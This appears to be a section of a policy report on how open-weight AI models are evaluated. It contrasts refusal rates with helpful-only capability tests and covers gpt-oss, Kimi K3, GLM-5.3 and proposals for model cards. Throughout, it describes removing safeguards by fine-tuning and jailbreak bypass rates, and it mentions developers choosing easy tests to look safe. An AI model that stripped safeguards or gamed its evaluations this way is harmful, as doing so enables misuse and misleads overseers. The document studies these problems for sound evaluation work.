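A host should give most weight to tests that imitate such customers by using disguised requests, long conversations and repeated attempts. Bowen and colleagues point out that testing a model with safeguards still gives only a lower bound on the harm an adversary could do with it, because nobody can try every jailbreak. If the host sells fine-tuning, its customers can change the weights, which makes the refusal rate much less useful.

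A host's good refusal rate is also weak evidence of whether a malicious customer will eventually get help, because the customer can download the same weights and run them elsewhere. The host has kept its own service from being used for harm, which is worthwhile, but it has no control over the other copies.

### Whether the effort of removal deters people

Defenders of refusal training can argue that most people will never alter a model. Bengio and colleagues agree that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards, though they still worry about highly motivated attackers. A refusal can also stop someone who asks on impulse. If altering the weights took a specialist several weeks, refusals would keep most people who intend misuse from getting an answer.

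Removing the safeguards takes much less than that, and misusers don't each have to repeat the work, because altered copies of many models are already public. NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, concludes that this free distribution limits the value of the safeguards. A person who can install the original can usually install an altered copy the same way, without knowing anything about training.

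A user still has to know that altered copies exist and decide to look for one. Hosting sites take some copies down, the largest models need expensive hardware, and some altered copies give worse answers. These obstacles probably matter a good deal for casual misuse, but much less for a group with money and a plan.

The number of harmful requests refused depends heavily on which copy of the model people choose to use. As another invented example, suppose 100 people each make one harmful request. The published model refuses 98% of such requests, and an altered copy refuses 5%.

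- If nobody uses the altered copy, about 2 people get an answer.
- If 10 people use it, about 11 get an answer: 1.8 from the published model and 9.5 from the altered copy.
- If 50 people use it, about 48 or 49 get an answer.

If the published model had no refusal training and complied as often as the altered copy, 95 people would have gotten an answer. So if 10 people seek out the altered copy, refusal training prevents about 84 harmful answers. The critics' argument doesn't contradict this large benefit. But raising the published model's refusal rate from 98% to 99% would prevent only about one more. Once most models refuse nearly everything in their published form, small differences between their refusal rates have little effect on total misuse.

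Counting answers also treats all the requests as equally serious. The 10 people who go looking for an altered copy are likely to be the most determined of the 100. If any of them wants to make a biological weapon, one answer could matter more than the 84 that the refusals prevented. The deterrence argument is therefore fairly strong for common, limited harms such as harassment or clumsy fraud, and weak for rare catastrophes. A refusal benchmark can't show how many people would give up after a refusal, because it tests only models.

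### Misleading numbers and unsupported claims

Some published safety results are misleading in themselves. A judge model may misclassify partial help as a refusal, or a developer may not report the system prompt that produced most of the refusals. The label "without guardrails" on Meta's cybersecurity tests was wrong. Better measurement or more accurate labeling can correct such errors.

The zero that gpt-oss scored on Gryphon Free Response correctly reflected the released model's refusals, and anyone who sent it the same questions under the same conditions should have expected much the same result. But the score doesn't show that gpt-oss lacked the knowledge to answer. More questions or a more accurate judge would only measure the refusals more precisely. Evaluators would need to test a version of the model that doesn't refuse, or limit their claim to how the released model behaves.

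Artificial Analysis says its Safety Index is meant to help users and decision-makers choose suitable models, and the scores can do that for people who will run the models unaltered. But even accurate scores do not support the firm's broader claim to simulate a "motivated actor" when that actor can download and retrain the model.

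## How capability is measured without refusals

To estimate what a motivated actor could get from a downloaded model, testers need a version that doesn't refuse. Developers call this a helpful-only model. They train or alter it to answer every request, including harmful ones, and normally keep it private.

A helpful-only evaluation starts with a version of the model that doesn't refuse. The developer, or anyone else with the weights, can make one by retraining a copy of the finished model. The copy should otherwise match the finished model. A version saved before safety training may lack skills the model learned later, and crude retraining can damage a model, as some attacks in TamperBench did.

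The testers then confirm that the refusals are gone by sending harmful requests and checking that the refusal rate is close to zero. They should also look for refusals on the capability test, since a model may answer general questions about crime but refuse a detailed one about pathogens. Meta's cybersecurity tests "without guardrails" did not meet this standard. An exam on harmless topics shows whether the alteration reduced the model's ability.

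Testers then try to draw out the model's best performance, a step called elicitation. They may adjust the prompts, give the model a web browser or a command line, train it on similar problems, or allow it more time and several attempts. A model that scores poorly without this help may do much better for an attacker who provides it.

Finally, the testers compare the score with others, because a result of 40% on a biology test means little by itself. Human experts' scores help show how capable the model is in absolute terms. The scores of available models help show its marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to what existing models and other sources already allow. A model could be capable enough to be dangerous and still add little risk if people can already download a similar one.

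### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI completed all four steps for gpt-oss and published the results on August 5, 2025, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. Its researchers imagined an attacker with technical experts, good reinforcement learning software, the ability to collect specialized data, and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train gpt-oss much further. That makes the attacker much better equipped than someone who removes refusals with 51 examples on a rented server.

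The researchers altered copies of the larger gpt-oss model. They trained one only to stop refusing, which brought its refusal rate on unsafe requests close to 0%. They trained others to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity. Comparing the first copy with the released model shows how much ability the released model's refusals hide, and comparing it with a specialized copy shows how much ability an attacker could add.

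#### Biology

The released gpt-oss refused often on only one of OpenAI's four main biology tests, Gryphon Free Response. This test requires long answers about the five stages of creating a biological threat, from the initial idea to release. An automated grader scores the answers against detailed rubrics, and human experts get about 20%. The released model scored 0.0 because it refused. The biology copy also refused most questions at the start of its training, but by the end it scored higher than the experts.

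Even if a model outscores the experts, its score doesn't show that someone could build a weapon by following its answers, because grading with a rubric can't establish whether the instructions work in a laboratory.

The table compares the biology copy's results on all four tests with those of o3 and three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The researchers also ran o3, a closed OpenAI model, in a helpful-only version.

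| Test | Task | Expert baseline | Copy compared with o3 | Copy compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about creating a biological threat | About 20% | Lower | About level with all three |
| Tacit Knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on know-how that is hard to look up | 80% | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Short answers identifying errors in laboratory protocols | 54% | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
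| TroubleshootingBench | Short answers explaining why an experiment went wrong | 80th percentile of 12 experts | Lower | Clearly higher than all three |

The copy did well on tests of written knowledge but remained worse than the experts at finding faults in protocols, even after training on data made for that purpose. TroubleshootingBench is the hardest of these tests to pass from memory because its 52 protocols could not be found online. Biologists wrote out protocols they had used themselves, then introduced errors.

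SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies risks from biotechnology, helped run four more tests. On average, the altered models scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with a web browser.

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from the browser. The researchers also ran the model many times on each question and took the most common answer, but this did not raise the scores.

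#### Cybersecurity

The released gpt-oss never refused on the cybersecurity tests, so removing refusals could not reveal any more capability. Many of these tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a deliberately vulnerable program to find hidden text. The researchers trained a copy on 264 challenges and tested it on a separate set of professional-level ones. The copy scored slightly higher than the released model, but the difference was within the margin of error, and it still scored below o3.

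The hardest tests were five simulated networks that required a series of linked steps. Every model scored 0% on these unless the researchers gave it hints. The models mostly failed because they managed their time badly, misused tools and gave up on promising approaches, problems that had little to do with security.

An attacker could also keep trying. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. Someone looking for flaws in published source code on their own computers might be able to make that many attempts. Against a live system, hundreds of failed attempts would probably attract attention.

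#### The comparison and the release decision

OpenAI did not give the rival open-weight models the same training or tools. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* acknowledges that the comparison therefore understates what the rivals could do in the worst case.

This overstates how much of an advance gpt-oss was, which is a cautious error because the study still concluded that it added little. A fairer comparison is between the released gpt-oss, without a browser, and the other models. On most of the biology tests, at least one of the other models already scored at or near its level.

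OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" level of capability, which in biology means that a model could meaningfully help novices create known threats. The altered copies of gpt-oss scored below o3 on average across OpenAI's own tests, and when they beat existing open-weight models, they did so only slightly. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss. OpenAI designed most of the tests and had an interest in the outcome, although SecureBio's involvement provides some outside evidence.

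The researchers point out a weakness in relying on marginal risk. If every developer checks only that its model is a small step beyond the last one, these steps could add up to a very dangerous open-weight model without any single release looking like a problem. They recommend considering absolute risk as well.

The method still works, but all these scores are out of date. In August 2025, OpenAI considered every model it had evaluated to be well below High in cybersecurity. By the following spring, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits (code that takes advantage of software flaws) on its own. Scoring below o3 would be little evidence that a model released today is safe.

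### The UK and US evaluation of Kimi K3

Governments have begun to make similar comparisons. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3 shortly after Moonshot launched it on July 16, 2026. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* came out on July 23, four days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights.

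The institutes tested the US closed models with system-level safeguards disabled, unlike in the public versions, so that refusals would interfere less with measuring what the models could do. This was unnecessary for Kimi K3, because its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits or attack a network.

If the institutes had used the public versions of the US models, refusals could have lowered those models' scores and made Kimi K3 look closer to them than it was. Turning off system-level safeguards does not remove trained refusals, and the institutes say only that it reduces refusals, so the comparison still isn't fully helpful-only.

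Although Kimi K3 did not refuse to attack, K2-Horizon's developers later gave it 0.975 for safety in harmful conversations, slightly more than their own model. A model can apparently score very well on a chat test and still carry out offensive work when a tester gives it tools and a target. This may happen especially easily in security work, since professional testers make the same requests as criminals.

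One of the institutes' tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model in this field as of June. Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The strongest models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

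The other main test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated company network with a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best US models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven.

One success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 2% to 40%, but it does prove that the model can complete the attack. The institutes conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, poorly defended business systems by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. Real networks may be harder to attack, since the simulated one has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

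The institutes call their findings preliminary. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run, and they based their estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber capability on ExploitBench alone. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports strong performance on self-contained technical tasks, including browser exploitation and memory corruption. Irregular found the model particularly good at adapting public exploit techniques to turn partial access into a complete attack. These results are consistent with Kimi K3's failure to get full control through V8, but someone who read only one of the two evaluations could badly misjudge the model.

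### Z.AI's delay of GLM-5.3

Z.AI introduced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, but held back the weights. The company said the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned and that it wanted to strengthen the safeguards first, according to KIberblick's German news article *GLM-5.3* (2026). Z.AI published the weights on August 28, after what *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes as two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners.

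*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly giving safety as the reason for delaying open weights. Concordia wrote a risk framework with Z.AI, so it is not a neutral observer.

Z.AI's model card, *GLM-5.3*, does not mention the delay but gives the reason for it. According to the card, cyber capability "developed faster than we expected" as Z.AI increased post-training. The card has no refusal rate, but it has results from three security tests, with the settings for each, and the table gives some of them.

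| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, finding flaws (score) | 77.2 | 80.0 | 84.5 | 83.8 | 83.6 |
| ExploitBench, writing exploits (score) | 24.4 | 32.2 | 54.4 | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved in 2 hours (of 869) | 29 | 36 | 105 | 181 | 216 |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved in 6 hours (of 869) | 39 | 70 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

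The ExploitBench scores for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 are almost identical to those the UK and US institutes published, which is a good reason to take the table seriously. GLM-5.3 finds flaws about as well as the two closed models but is far behind them at exploiting those flaws. Its narrow lead on CyberGym means little because the gap to Fable 5 is smaller than the sampling error, and Z.AI tested Fable 5 with its "fallback" active, which may have lowered Fable 5's score.

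These results are also not from a helpful-only model. Z.AI does not describe a version of GLM-5.3 without trained refusals, so if the model declined any of the tasks, its scores understate its ability. Even so, an official worried about misuse would learn more from this card than from Gemma 4's paragraph about minimal policy violations.

Z.AI's protections for GLM-5.3 included systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, as well as training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is part of the weights, and it does not seem to have been very effective. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques never worked against Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.AI. Closed models can also have extra layers of protection that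 downloaded weights lack. The researchers also report that the US center's own assessment, published in September, rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

The two-week delay may have helped defenders more than it improved the safeguards, since the security partners could look for flaws before attackers had the weights. Z.AI says it has found more than 2,400 flaws with GLM models, including some in the Linux kernel, and that more than 1,000 of them were rated serious, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

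People disagree about how much danger the release added. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned three days after the launch that open-weight models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that the threat may be smaller than feared, citing the institutes' results for Kimi K3. But Kimi K3 is a poor guide to GLM-5.3, which scored 22 points higher on ExploitBench.

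### Kimi K3.1 Pro with and without security data

In October 2026, Moonshot AI tried to reduce a model's hacking ability before publishing its weights, and measured the result. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training. The company noticed that the model's ability to find and exploit flaws rose steadily as this training increased. Maier explains that Moonshot traced the rise to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

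Moonshot then ran an internal test on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel and Node.js, with the software's normal protections on. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to achieve arbitrary code execution. A version trained without the data removal solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81.0%. Constantin reports that, on the same test, Kimi K3 solved 33.3% and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open model, solved 85.7%.

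Unlike the comparisons that remove refusals, this one leaves them in place, but they probably had little effect on either score, given how readily Kimi K3 attempted offensive work. Missing training data affects what a model knows how to do, so training away K3.1 Pro's refusals would not automatically recover the lost 9.5 points.

Without the data removal, training raised the score about 57 points above Kimi K3's. Removing the data reduced that gain by only about a sixth. Most of the skill seems to come with general coding ability, which Moonshot did not want to remove.

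The test may also be too small to measure the reduction well. All four scores match whole numbers of tasks out of 21: 19 for the unfiltered version, 17 for the released model, 7 for Kimi K3 and 18 for DeepSeek's model. The real total could be a multiple of 21, but if it is 21, removing the data lowered the model's score by two tasks. The 95% intervals would then be about 71% to 97% for the unfiltered version and 60% to 92% for the released one, and chance could easily explain the gap. The improvement over Kimi K3 is much too large to explain that way.

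Moonshot's comparison also does not test whether later training restores the skill. Plenty of security material is public, and anyone with enough computing power could train the released model on it. The unfiltered version shows that this base model can reach at least 90.5% with Moonshot's data and resources. Removing the data achieved very little if an outsider could reach that score in a few days, but a good deal if doing so would take a seven-figure budget. OpenAI addressed this kind of question for gpt-oss by training the model further and then measuring it again.

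Moonshot justifies the release partly by marginal risk. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company told reporters that it aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot also says K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that have been public for at least three months.

Other open-weight models are a stricter baseline for this purpose than closed models, whose owners can limit who uses a dangerous skill. By Moonshot's figures, the unfiltered version would have scored above DeepSeek's model and the released version scores below it, but the test has 21 tasks, so each difference would be a single task.

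### What capability tests can miss

A capability test gives a lower bound, because somebody with better methods might get the model to solve a task it failed. The bound can be far below what the same base model could do with more training. GLM-5.2 scores about 24 on ExploitBench, while GLM-5.3, which has the same base model, scores 54. Z.AI attributes every gain to post-training. Most attackers have far less expertise than Z.AI, but some governments might match it.

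Even a simple setting such as the time limit can affect measured capability. Kimi K3 solved 36 ExploitGym tasks with a two-hour limit and 70 with a six-hour limit, so testers who stopped after two hours would have missed about half the tasks it could solve in six.

OpenAI's researchers list several reasons they may have underestimated gpt-oss's capabilities. Their training sets were fairly small and had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They gave the model basic tools, while other teams had improved results with software that splits a job among several agents. They also did not train the model on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining, which might have supplied missing knowledge.

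Proxy benchmarks introduce a different kind of error. Most of OpenAI's biology tests were harmless stand-ins for difficult steps in creating a biological threat, so, as with WMDP, a high score doesn't necessarily mean a model can really help with the dangerous task. A model could also fail a test because of its format and still be useful for that task.

The score leaves out some things that affect real misuse. OpenAI's researchers mention how often a model makes things up and how easy it is to fine-tune or run. KIberblick gives 217 gigabytes as the minimum for GLM-5.3 and calls the hardware requirement "brutal". That will keep many casual users from running the model themselves, whatever its exploit scores.

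The scores can also go out of date. Published weights don't change, but people can connect them to better tools, run them on cheaper hardware, or train them with methods that didn't exist when the developer ran its tests. A web browser alone accounted for much of gpt-oss's improvement in biology.

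## Proposals for reporting both measures in model cards

A developer who has tested a model with and without its refusals still has to decide which results to publish. Since early 2025, several groups have proposed what developers should report. They agree that a refusal rate alone is not enough for an open-weight model, but differ on who should see the capability results and how much testing to require.

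### FAR.AI's proposal

In March 2025, Bowen and colleagues proposed that companies building the most advanced models report results with and without safeguards, as well as how well those safeguards withstand attack. For an open-weight model, that includes attacks by people who can change the weights.

The proposal requires the "pre-mitigation" model to comply with every request it is able to help with. Companies had been using vaguer terms. Anthropic, for example, had tested a "low-refusal" version of Claude without explaining how often it still refused. Developers who train for helpfulness and refusal together would have to make a pre-mitigation version specially for the test.

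Bowen and colleagues propose that companies give their full methods and results to a government body such as an AI safety institute, which would write a public summary for the model card. Government testers would also get confidential access to the pre-mitigation model. At a minimum, the public would learn whether the model had crossed a stated level of capability, but not its score. Bowen and colleagues encourage companies to do this voluntarily but want governments to require it.

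The private channel addresses the objection that published results could advertise a dangerous model. A ranked list of biology scores would help someone choose a downloadable model for work on a pathogen. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), suggests different levels of detail for three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the model's developer. Evaluators would tell the public how they built and checked a set of hazardous questions, but would not publish the questions or the details of successful attacks.

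Keeping the score secret is less useful for an open-weight model than for a closed one. Once the weights are public, anyone with modest skills can remove the refusals and run a public test such as WMDP. Secrecy would barely slow that person down, but it would leave officials and hosting companies without the result. Developers have a better case for withholding the hazardous questions and the most effective training recipe, because publishing them could save an attacker real work. If even the score seems too dangerous to publish, the developer probably shouldn't release the weights.

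Reporting only whether a model crossed a threshold also hides how close it came. If the limit is 60% on a biology test, models that score 20% and 59% are both below it, though a little extra training could push the second one over.

Bowen and colleagues also warn that a company making a helpful-only copy has created something worth stealing, and they recommend strict security for it. Once the original weights were public, a thief would gain little by stealing a copy that only lacks refusals, because the thief could make the same copy from those weights. A copy that the developer had also trained to excel at biology, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, would need much better protection.

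### The safety card template

Chae and colleagues wrote a template for a "safety card" intended for people who build on an open-weight model. The developer would fill in the card at release and publish it with the model on a site such as Hugging Face. Anyone who fine-tuned the model and shared the result would repeat the safety tests and update or replace the card.

The scheme is voluntary and would cover many models that California's frontier AI law does not. That law, which took effect in January 2026, applies only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, and Chae and colleagues say that most open-weight models fall below that threshold.

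The template has separate fields for the developer to describe how the model responded to five kinds of harmful request: direct, reworded, presented as fiction or role-play, built up over several messages, and made with a jailbreak. Other fields cover the number of test requests, the evaluation date and any judge model. A refusal rate reported with these details would be much easier to interpret than Gemma 4's paragraph about minimal violations. But the template has no field for over-refusal.

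A section on open-weight risks has a box to tick if testing confirmed that fine-tuning can bypass the safeguards. The developer can also state how much effort this took and which method worked best. A detailed description of the method would be the kind of information that ISED wants evaluators to keep from the public, but a general answer such as "fine-tuning" would avoid the problem.

The template has no field for what the model can do once its refusals are gone. Two models could have identical entries, showing that each refuses 95% of direct requests until someone trains it on 50 examples, even if one has almost no knowledge of biology and the other can find faults in virology protocols. A developer could add a helpful-only score to the section for benchmark results, but that section is optional. Chae and colleagues put "provenance over benchmarks", meaning they care most about which other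 models and data shaped the model. That may suit a company trying to understand a model's tendencies, but an official worried about weapons needs the helpful-only score, and adding one field for it would be enough.

Developers would fill in the card themselves, so they could pick flattering results. Chae and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest outside audits, checks by hosting sites and independent benchmarking. They also argue that selective disclosure is harder when the card has to agree with the model's license and acceptable-use policy. This requirement would do little to prevent selective reporting of capability scores, because licenses and use policies don't normally contain test results.

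Another objection is that mandatory disclosures, such as privacy notices, often burden companies without informing anyone. Chae and colleagues reply that the readers of model cards have more technical knowledge than ordinary consumers. They still worry about overloading the card and say they tried to limit the template to what readers need.

### Testing altered copies before release

Casper and colleagues examined the documentation for ten popular language-model families released in 2025, each from a different leading open-weight developer. Six developers described some curation of training data for safety, but only the developer of gpt-oss reported testing a deliberately altered copy of the model. The others may have run such tests without reporting them.

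Casper and colleagues consider these tests necessary, but they also describe several unsolved problems that make a standard test hard to write:

- Most research uses fine-tuning to remove safeguards, but people can also merge models, prune connections or compress the weights. A safeguard may withstand one method and fail against another.
- Even a single fine-tuning attack can use many different settings and training examples. Trying them all would cost too much, and researchers don't yet know which ones they can safely skip.
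- Studies measure an attacker's effort in different units, including training steps, tokens and computing power, so their results are hard to compare.
- Hosting sites have far more models than anyone can test this way.

Without common tests, Casper and colleagues warn, developers could miss dangerous abilities or add superficial safeguards just to pass.

In November 2026, Tse and colleagues published a framework meant for use before these problems are solved. It covers open-weight models at or near the frontier in risky subjects. Before release, developers would test each model's worst-case abilities under adversarial fine-tuning, which Tse and colleagues call "a necessary step". Developers would also give auditors full access to the weights and compare the model with existing tools and closed models. They would repeat the affected tests after any material change to the training, tools or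 form of release.

The results would guide the decision about release. The developer would release the model fully only if the remaining risk was broadly acceptable for both the original model and altered versions, including uncensored ones. Otherwise, the developer would restrict, stage or suspend the release. Tse and colleagues also want detailed model cards, technical reports and evaluation data to accompany the weights, but they do not set a format for reporting capability with and without refusals, so a developer could follow their testing advice and still publish a card that was hard to compare with others.

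A simpler proposal is for developers to try to remove their own models' refusals before release and publish the results. If removal was easy and the model was highly capable, the developer could limit access or keep the weights private. This would be a useful start, but no published defense withstands a determined attacker, so most developers would report success, and that result alone would hardly distinguish one model from another. Capability tests on the altered copy, which the developer would already have, would be much more informative.

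#### What small developers can afford

Small developers could reasonably object that they can't afford all this. Removing refusals is usually cheap, and so is running a multiple-choice test on the altered copy, but expert-written tests and serious elicitation are expensive. Few small developers could match the seven-figure budget that OpenAI assumed in its tests of gpt-oss.

Tse and colleagues would match the evaluation to the model's capability. A release that exceeded the best closed models would need the most intensive tests, an outside audit and continued monitoring. One at about the same level would need standardized tests, and one well below it would need only a simplified evaluation. This answers the cost objection well, but the developer still needs some evidence that the model belongs in the last group, so a cheap capability test should be the minimum.

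*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) recommends that researchers document how effective and how burdensome their tests are. Regulators could then accept a less burdensome test if it was equally effective. For example, if a multiple-choice test reliably led to the same release decisions as weeks of expert grading, a small developer could use the multiple-choice test. Someone would first have to run both tests on a range of models to check that the decisions matched.

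### An example card entry

The table shows how a model card could report both measures. The model and all the numbers are invented. Ranges in parentheses are 95% confidence intervals.

| Entry | Invented result |
|---|---|
| Refusal rate of the released model | 98.0% of 500 harmful requests (96.4% to 98.9%) |
| Over-refusal rate | 8.0% of 500 harmless lookalikes (5.9% to 10.7%) |
| Capability of the released model | 18% correct on 200 biology troubleshooting questions (13% to 24%), with 120 refusals |
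| Capability without safeguards | 52% correct on the same questions (45% to 59%), with 2 refusals |
| Effort needed for removal | 200 training examples and 40 minutes on one server, costing about $30; general exam score fell from 71% to 70% |
| Comparison models | Best existing open-weight model, altered and tested the same way: 49% (42% to 56%). Human biologists: 61% |
| Elicitation used | Web browser, three prompt styles, one attempt per question, no extra biology training |

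A real card would also name the sets of requests, the system prompt and the judge.

Without the refusal rate, a school might see the score of 52% and conclude that the model will readily help pupils with dangerous biology, even though the published model refuses almost all such requests. The confidence interval, which ISED recommends for almost all evaluations, should also keep readers from making too much of a one-point lead over a rival model.

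If the card left out over-refusal, a reader might attribute the refusal rate to good judgment when the model could be refusing anything that mentions a virus. The 8% over-refusal rate shows that the model usually distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, though a biology teacher might still find its refusals frustrating.

The two capability scores are most useful together. If a model card left out the 52% score without safeguards, the 98% refusal rate and 18% biology score would look reassuring, and an official might conclude that the model knew little biology. If the card gave only the 52% score, a company planning to host the model might expect its customers to get that level of help, even though refusals lower the score by 34 points for customers who ask plainly and can't alter the weights.

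Someone with some programming skill could get the model to 52% in an hour for the price of a meal. A reader who didn't know how little effort removal takes might assume that only a large laboratory could do this. The one-point drop on the general exam suggests that the alteration did little damage to the model. If the exam score had fallen by 30 points, the biology score would probably understate what a more careful attacker could achieve.

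The release scores 52% and the best existing open-weight model scores 49%. The intervals overlap so much that this test gives little reason to think the release adds to what people can already get. Without the comparison models, the 52% could look like a dangerous advance. But the release is also not far behind human biologists, and even a small improvement could matter at that level.

#### Easy tests

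Developers could choose tests that are likely to make their models look safe. They could measure refusals with requests so blunt that every model declines them, and dangerous capabilities with tasks so hard that every model fails, like the simulated networks in OpenAI's study. Reporting scores for comparison models helps expose both kinds of test, because all the models would score nearly the same.

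Bowen and colleagues want standardized methods, which would leave developers less choice. ISED proposes keeping a large share of test questions unpublished, ideally held by an impartial outside body, so that developers can't train their models on them. It also wants evaluators to declare conflicts of interest. But it warns that overly rigid standards can encourage gaming, since developers would know exactly which tests they had to pass. A fixed set of common tests with some private questions, plus tests chosen by outsiders, would probably be harder to game than either alone.

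#### Weak elicitation

If the card did not describe the elicitation, readers would probably take 52% as the model's limit, when it is only what one team achieved with a browser, three prompt styles and no biology training. The confidence interval covers the choice of questions but not how hard the team tried, so a developer who made almost no effort could honestly publish a low score with a narrow interval.

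Bowen and colleagues recommend treating capability results as lower bounds and leaving a safety margin. Suppose the developer has decided not to release any model that could score 60%. The example model scored 8 points below that limit, but if extra biology training typically added 10 points, a cautious developer would treat it as over the limit.

A card could also state what kind of attacker the elicitation was meant to imitate. Tse and colleagues describe four: ordinary users, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and groups with resources comparable to the original developer's. The example corresponds roughly to the second, so an official concerned about the fourth would know that the test had not tried to match such a group. Naming the attacker makes weak elicitation easier to spot, but it doesn't establish how much effort is enough. Casper and colleagues list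 sensitivity to elicitation among the problems that current testing tools don't fully address.

### What developers and governments have adopted

OpenAI's August 2025 documents for gpt-oss come closest to the example card. OpenAI put much of the capability testing in a separate paper, so readers who look only at the default safety scores could miss it.

A second developer, the American AI company Thinking Machines, has since published a similar set of tests. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, from July 2026, describes how the company assessed its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small. Four outside organizations tested the models before release, including FAR.AI, which covered weapons and cybersecurity. The company also trained helpful-only versions and ran its tests for dangerous abilities on them.

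According to Thinking Machines, the helpful-only versions gave no new help with weapons or cyberattacks and remained comparable to existing open-weight models, so the company concluded that releasing the weights was unlikely to add material risk. Comparing with existing open-weight models is the right way to judge marginal risk, but the post doesn't give scores, intervals or the cost of removing refusals. Readers can't tell whether "comparable" means slightly better or slightly worse, or how hard the company tried to draw out the models' abilities. Adding these figures would make the account similar to the example card.

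Governments have also adopted parts of the proposals. In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) ask signatories whose models pose systemic risk to report to the EU's AI Office before release. The report should compare the risks when safeguards are in place with the risks when the model's abilities are fully drawn out. Smaller firms may provide less detail. The UK and US institutes' assessment of Kimi K3 resembles the public summaries that Bowen and colleagues wanted governments to write, but Moonshot's own card for the model doesn't include the findings.

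Z.AI helped write the November 2026 framework, which came out about three months after the company's card for GLM-5.3. That card has no results for a version of the model without refusals. When Z.AI releases its next frontier model, readers can check whether the company ran the worst-case tests it now recommends and published the results.
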